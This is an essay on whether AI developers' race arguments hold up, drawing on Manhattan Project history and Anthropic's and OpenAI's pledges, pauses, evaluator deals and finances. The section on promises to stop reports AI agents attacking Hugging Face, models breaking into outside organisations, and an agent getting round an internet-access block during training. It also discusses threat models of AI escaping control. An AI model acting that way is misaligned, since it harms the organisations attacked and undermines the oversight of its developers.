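| Possible disaster: we race | 45 | 20 |

In the ordinary race, we do better by racing whether or not the other country does, which is Bessent's reasoning. Once disaster is possible, we still do better to race if the other country races, but to go slowly if it goes slowly. Each country would then hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Inspections and talks could supply that trust, so they matter far more in this game than in the ordinary one.

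Whether racing is the better choice depends on how likely disaster is and how bad it would be. With these numbers, racing against a slow country is better until the chance of disaster passes one in three, so it would be better at Hubinger's 10 per cent but not at Irving's 50. But extinction scores only a little worse than coming second in the table. If it scored −1,000 instead of zero, racing would stop being the better choice at a chance of about 3 per cent. Bessent's remark that nothing else matters makes sense only if coming second is the worst thing that can happen, and somebody who accepts Hubinger's estimate cannot believe that.

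The consequences of coming second are also unclear. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds his claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." Bauschard asks how a slight advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why it should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control its own AI. The United States also still has nuclear weapons, and anyone who thinks AI would make them useless as a deterrent has to explain how.

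### It was coming anyway

Hinton gave *The New York Times* his "normal excuse" in 2023, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He also said he had once expected AI smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more. The excuse is plausible for his own research. Several people independently worked out the main method for training neural networks between the 1970s and the mid-1980s, much as several laboratories were close to finding fission. Few people would blame him for the method, since he could not have foreseen in 1986 what companies would do with it.

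The claim is weaker for those who run the companies. Sam Altman emailed Musk in May 2015 that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. By the end of that year, he and Musk had helped found OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, which alarmed Google into rushing out its own chatbot. Altman may have been right that somebody would build powerful AI eventually, but he helped determine how soon.

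Powerful AI now requires vast data centres, which only a few companies and governments can pay for, and chips that very few factories can make. That makes it more like the Manhattan Project than the discovery of fission. Karpf says nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulations change what companies find profitable. Ball thinks the industry has encouraged people to treat technical progress as a law of nature. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an essay that compares AI developers with bomb scientists, concludes from Los Alamos that scientists have considerable influence and must answer for how they use it.

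That lesson may overstate the power of any one engineer, since an AI company can usually replace someone who resigns. But an industry that depends on so few companies is unusually easy for governments to slow down, so its leaders are poorly placed to claim that nobody could slow it.

### Welcoming a successor

A few people accept that AI may replace humanity and do not mind. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, said in 2023 that people should prepare for a succession from humanity to AI rather than resist it. In *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, Liron Shapira debates the pseudonymous writer Lumpenspace, who gives humanity a 30 per cent chance of being superseded and is comfortable with that. When Shapira raises the example of a superintelligence that fills the universe with paperclips, Lumpenspace answers that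 this will never happen because it would be boring.

But people feel boredom, and nobody has shown that a machine would. Many researchers hold that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, however pointless it looks to us. Lumpenspace also says that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would think, so it is hard to see how he can be sure that it would not have dull ambitions.

Defenders of this view often compare AI to children, who also replace their parents and turn out differently than expected. The comparison would be fair if people lived out their lives and left the world to wiser machines. It does not excuse developers who build AI knowing there is a good chance it will kill people. Even someone who thinks a world of AI minds would be better than ours needs the consent of the people it would replace.

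### How far the bomb is a guide

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, uses Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to explain why its makers continued. He lists their belief that the bomb was inevitable, their fear of an enemy, the weapons' value as a sign of national power, and their inability to believe that a catastrophe would happen. He finds the same reasons among AI developers and concludes that superintelligence, if it is possible, will very probably be built.

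The resemblance is real, but Tallarita mixes reasons that might justify building a dangerous technology with reasons that only explain why people build it. Fear of an enemy could justify a weapon. National prestige explains why governments want one, and disbelief explains how a scientist can live with building it, but neither shows that the work is right. Tallarita admits that although he has worried about AI since 2015, when he read Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, the danger has not meaningfully affected his life choices.

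His prediction also rests on the history of the atomic bomb, which naturally contains many reasons for continuing because the bomb was built. He would have found reasons for holding back if he had also read about Asilomar, or about the biologists who stopped working towards mirror bacteria. AI differs from those cases in an important way because there is far more money in it.

Tallarita quotes the passage in which Frisch and Peierls recommended a counter-threat as the best answer to a German bomb. Rotblat likewise wanted a bomb that would deter Germany without being used. But an AI model has to be used to cure diseases or earn money, so its developer cannot rely on Rotblat's distinction between having a technology and using it. Some of the danger may also come before release, while a company is training and testing a model.

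A counter-threat also works only on someone who can be frightened by it. If China used AI to attack American power stations, the threat of an attack in return might deter it, so the bomb is a fair model for that danger. Hubinger describes a different danger, in which a company's own system escapes its control. Owning a second powerful system would not deter the first. The second system might help fight the first, as Amodei suggests when he calls well-directed AI one of the best tools against AI that others build carelessly. But this would help only a company that had kept control of its own system, and Hubinger says nobody yet knows how to keep control of a superintelligence. Tallarita notes that the bomb has plausibly limited the risk of another world war by making direct war between nuclear powers close to suicidal. An AI arms race would bring no such benefit where the danger is an accident.

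Such differences are probably why Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Saunders uses the analogy more cautiously. He does not ask whether AI is like the bomb. He imagines himself as a young physicist who joins the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, and asks what rules would have protected him from his own mistakes. He wants principles that hold even if his forecast is wrong, or if the people around him have misled him. Four of them bear directly on the arguments for racing:

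| Saunders's principle | What happened with the bomb | What an AI developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Write down when you would stop | Almost everyone at Los Alamos stayed after Germany was beaten | Turn from more capable models to more reliable ones once the lead is large enough |
| Keep checking how close the rival is | Compton assumed in 1942 that German physicists knew as much as he did | Track the data centres China is actually building |
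| Seriously try something other than racing | Nobody tried Bohr's proposal for openness | Negotiate, and make it easier for the rival's researchers to emigrate |
| Seek the broadest legitimate authority you can | Officials kept most of Congress in the dark | Involve people with no stake in the outcome, and the public where possible |

Another principle is that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Saunders thinks that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but that ten times might be. He would probably have refused to accept a one in a thousand risk of igniting the atmosphere.

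This principle is harder to defend than the ones in the table. Frisch and Peierls had nothing like overwhelming evidence in 1940, so it would have ruled out building the bomb, even though Saunders can imagine having joined the project. He says he fears the consequences of acting more than those of not acting, because some failures are permanent. But a Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons might have been permanent too. Like John Forge's rule about weapons designers, the principle fixes in advance which way uncertainty should count. That is more reasonable for AI than for the bomb. In 1940 the worst outcome of refusing was a Nazi victory, while the worst outcome Hubinger fears from AI is the death of everyone, including the people the builders set out to protect.

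Developers can follow the principles about stopping and about checking on the rival without settling how dangerous AI is. These principles would have hardly burdened the physicists in 1940, and by the end of 1944 they would have given them a reason to stop. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a kind of exit condition, but he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

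## Whether AI companies act on the reasons they state

Anthropic used to be more specific about when it would stop. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outpaced the safeguards the policy required. Anyone could compare that promise with the company's later actions, as historians have compared Rotblat's reasons with his departure from Los Alamos.

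The tests that helped with the physicists (what records from the time show, whether they stopped when a reason no longer held, what they sacrificed, and whether their private words matched their public ones) are harder to apply to a company, because its founders, executives and staff may have different motives. Whether AI developers believe their own warnings is also a separate question from whether they build AI for the reasons they give. Someone could sincerely fear the technology and still work on it mainly for the money.

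### Promises to stop

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy so that it no longer promised to pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* that stopping while rivals raced ahead would help nobody.

This is the careful-builder argument on which Anthropic was founded. The 2023 promise went further than the argument required, so withdrawing it does not show that the argument was insincere. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping is expensive, and by 2026 it would have been very expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than thirteen times that of a year earlier, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. A sincere believer in the careful-builder argument and a company protecting its income would both have made the change.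 Whatever the motive, the new condition is weak. If several companies each wait for a significant lead before they pause, most will never pause, since only one can be ahead.

OpenAI has made promises of this kind too. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether a rival met that condition, and the company has never announced that one did. In July 2023, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Ten months later, both leaders of that research resigned and OpenAI broke up the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and *Fortune* reported that the team never got anything near the promised share. Breaking this promise reflects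 worse on OpenAI than the change of policy does on Anthropic. Fear of rivals is a weaker excuse for OpenAI, because setting aside some computing power would have slowed it down without taking it out of the race.

Both companies did stop some of their work in the summer of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an OpenAI agent got round a block on internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot, OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable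 models. Later that month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

A company that cares only about money would still pause after an accident, as an airline grounds its planes after a crash. OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry and possible lawsuits, and in November California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company put growth before safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. The short pauses could therefore reflect either sincere concern for safety or self-interest. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, because the faults appeared in internal tests and the company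 could have released the model anyway. But it also had a commercial motive, since few businesses would want to buy a model that exceeds its instructions.

In these episodes the companies gave up weeks of work and at least one product launch, so their concern for safety is not only talk. A harder test would be a model that looked dangerous but obeyed its users and sold well, while a rival was about to overtake its developer. Nobody outside the companies has seen how they would act in that situation.

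Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports a new promise that Amodei made on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Taken literally, this restores what the policy dropped in February, and it does not mention a lead. But he gave no threshold and named nobody outside the company to judge whether Anthropic had met it, so a breach would be harder to identify than a breach of the 2023 promise.

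### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

The best records from the time concern OpenAI, because a lawsuit made many of its early messages public. Elon Musk sued the company in 2024, accusing Altman and others of abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2015, Altman had told Musk in an email that nobody could stop AI, and suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". He proposed that the technology belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, that the staff get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked, and that the project support all regulation.

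The plan therefore included both the public benefit and the money from the beginning, and Altman hid neither from Musk. His fear of what Google might do is harder to assess. Musk was rich and had called AI probably our biggest existential threat the year before, so this was the argument most likely to win him over. But Altman had written much the same on his public blog that February, before he had an AI company to promote.

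By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and they were arguing over who would control a commercial company. That September Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and another founder, Greg Brockman. He wrote that Musk had said he did not want to control the final technology, but had shown in the negotiations how much absolute control mattered to him. He told Altman that the reasons Altman gave for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked, "Is AGI [artificial general intelligence] truly your primary motivation?" Sutskever had worked with Altman for nearly two years and still could not tell, so outsiders are unlikely to establish Altman's motives from published documents.

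In 2017, Brockman wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" This is the strongest direct evidence of a financial motive at any of these companies, because he was not writing for an audience. OpenAI has complained that Musk's lawyers took passages out of context. The question may have been a passing thought, and a man choosing between two kinds of company would naturally ask what each would pay. The entry shows that money was one of Brockman's reasons, but not that he would have left without it.

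Later conduct is better evidence. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' profits, with any excess going to the nonprofit, but it removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025. That year Brockman was also among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state laws on AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 2015 promise to support all regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Anthropic may benefit from rules that new competitors would find expensive, but its money also supported limits on Anthropic itself.

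### People who left

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI's governance team in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human level. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the practice, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and he kept his. His refusal is still evidence that he meant what he said about why he left, because he expected to lose the shares when he refused.

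Jacob Coxon is a closer parallel to Rotblat. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and in 2026 he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, he found the company's efforts sincere but came to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He had joined because he thought a careful company could do this work safely, and he left in September when he no longer believed that.

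Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that an Anthropic employee resigned two months before his first shares in the company would have vested. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, yet his resignation post accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, which weakened his case but makes the rest of his account more believable. His post had more than 115 million views, and a sceptic could see that attention as a motive, but few people would expect it when they resign.

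Coxon had worked at both companies and thought their staff differed. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report that reproduces much of his post, he said that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. People at Anthropic understood it well, he said, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do the work themselves. If he is right, many of Anthropic's staff sincerely hold the careful-builder argument, while many of OpenAI's do not need such an argument because they do not feel they are taking a terrible risk. He is only one witness, though, and had spent just four months at Anthropic.

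A few resignations cannot show why thousands of others stayed. Some of those who stayed may have weighed the same facts and reached a different conclusion, as Rotblat's colleagues did.

### The promise to let outsiders in

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. A company that keeps such a promise gives up some control over what the public learns. But according to Reuters, as carried in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible.

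By late November the two companies had made these arrangements, among others:

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess the risks of its models | Six people with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
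| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
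| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Limited to that run, within which METR sets its own priorities | After OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Check OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | After OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training | "Deep access", not further defined | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

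Anthropic has so far kept its promise only with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. In May, before the promise, METR (2026) published a critical review of Anthropic's claims about the risks of automating AI research, so the company was accepting some outside scrutiny before the summer's incidents. The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company and the first evaluator that Anthropic named, is less reassuring. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they do other significant business. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements. Accenture is much too large to depend on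 Anthropic, but it does have an interest in preserving their partnership.

OpenAI has not kept its promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to its staff. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

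In October OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell which account is true without the evidence. Either way, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

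In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but says that it falls short of what Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the voluntary accord that Trump and the companies signed at the White House, and did not mention Altman's pledge. One would expect a company concerned about its reputation to make an easy promise, then do something narrower once lawyers and managers had worked out what keeping it would involve. But the same might happen if a chief executive meant the promise and had not asked them first.

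Even with good access, investigators may not be able to analyze all the evidence themselves. Three researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that they had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

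### Money

Anthropic's listing made the financial interest easier to measure. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion. The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that each of the seven founders owns between 231 million and 244 million shares, so each stake was worth between $22 billion and $24 billion at the closing price.

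Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares to philanthropic causes. If they do, each will still have more than $4 billion, so the pledge reduces the financial motive without removing it. Giving away tens of billions also brings influence, which some of them may want more than money. The founders will jointly control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, in The Standard, reports that the company's share prospectus warned investors that this arrangement could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. People who meant to slow down when necessary would want this control, but so would people who liked being in charge. The founders' power is limited by a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and which can elect a majority of the directors.

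The staff have a different interest, which is their equity in the company. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that outstanding share options were worth about $98 billion on paper at the end of June, and that about half of that had already vested. The prospectus does not show how the options are distributed, so nobody can say how rich a typical employee is. Because of selling restrictions, many cannot sell most of their shares yet. A further $23.7 billion in share awards depends largely on employees staying, over an average of about two years. That gives them a strong reason not to follow Coxon, whatever they think about the danger.

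Anthropic's founders left good jobs at OpenAI to start a company that might have failed. That is some evidence of conviction, though ambitious people also leave good jobs to start companies. It is almost no evidence about the motives of somebody who joined in 2026. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, so more than four in five arrived when it was already one of the most valuable private companies in the world. At OpenAI, the staff's financial interest was visible in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board took him back, while they were waiting for a share sale that would have made many of them rich. Loyalty to Altman and distrust of the board would explain the letter equally well.

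A researcher can truly fear extinction and still build AI for the money. Suppose she thinks that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that her resignation would lower it by one part in a million. Staying adds almost nothing to her own risk of dying and may make her a fortune. This is Glover's problem again, and it means that proof that she fears extinction doesn't show why she builds AI.

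Altman is an unusual case because he told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI. If he has a motive besides the mission, it is probably closer to control, which Sutskever asked about in 2017, than to salary or shares.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics go further and say that the developers do not believe their warnings at all, and talk of extinction to make their products sound powerful. If so, one would expect the warnings to have begun when the developers had something to sell, to be stronger in public than in private, and to avoid admissions that would worry customers. One would also not expect people with nothing to gain to repeat them.

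The record gives little support to the claim that AI companies profess fear for publicity. Altman and others expressed the fear years before they had a product, though it may have helped them find donors and recruits. Coxon, who has no Anthropic shares to promote, says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but are more frightened in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He names nobody, and people in a company where fear is normal may exaggerate it to one another. Still, he describes them playing down their fear in public, whereas a publicity campaign would exaggerate it. In a public reply agreeing with Coxon, Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.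 The admission was very bad publicity shortly before a share sale.

Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence than it looks. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes about 94 pages of risks, including an incident too costly for the company to insure against. Companies list every risk they can think of because investors can sue over one they left out, and a long list does them little harm. The prospectus does at least show that Anthropic was not frightening the public while reassuring its investors. The same document also implied that the company's market might be worth $40 trillion.

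A milder version of the marketing claim, that a company's caution can be sincere and still help its business, is much more plausible. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full version because people might misuse it, and newspapers around the world reported on a program too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been honest, but it was also excellent publicity. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei says that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that the world needs the same models to avoid disaster.

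When a company's beliefs and interests favour the same action like this, its conduct cannot show which one motivated it. A company might therefore be sincere about the danger and still talk more about the risks that make its models sound impressive or its rivals sound careless. One way to check is to see whether the company published warnings that embarrass it, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had broken into other organisations, before an outsider did.
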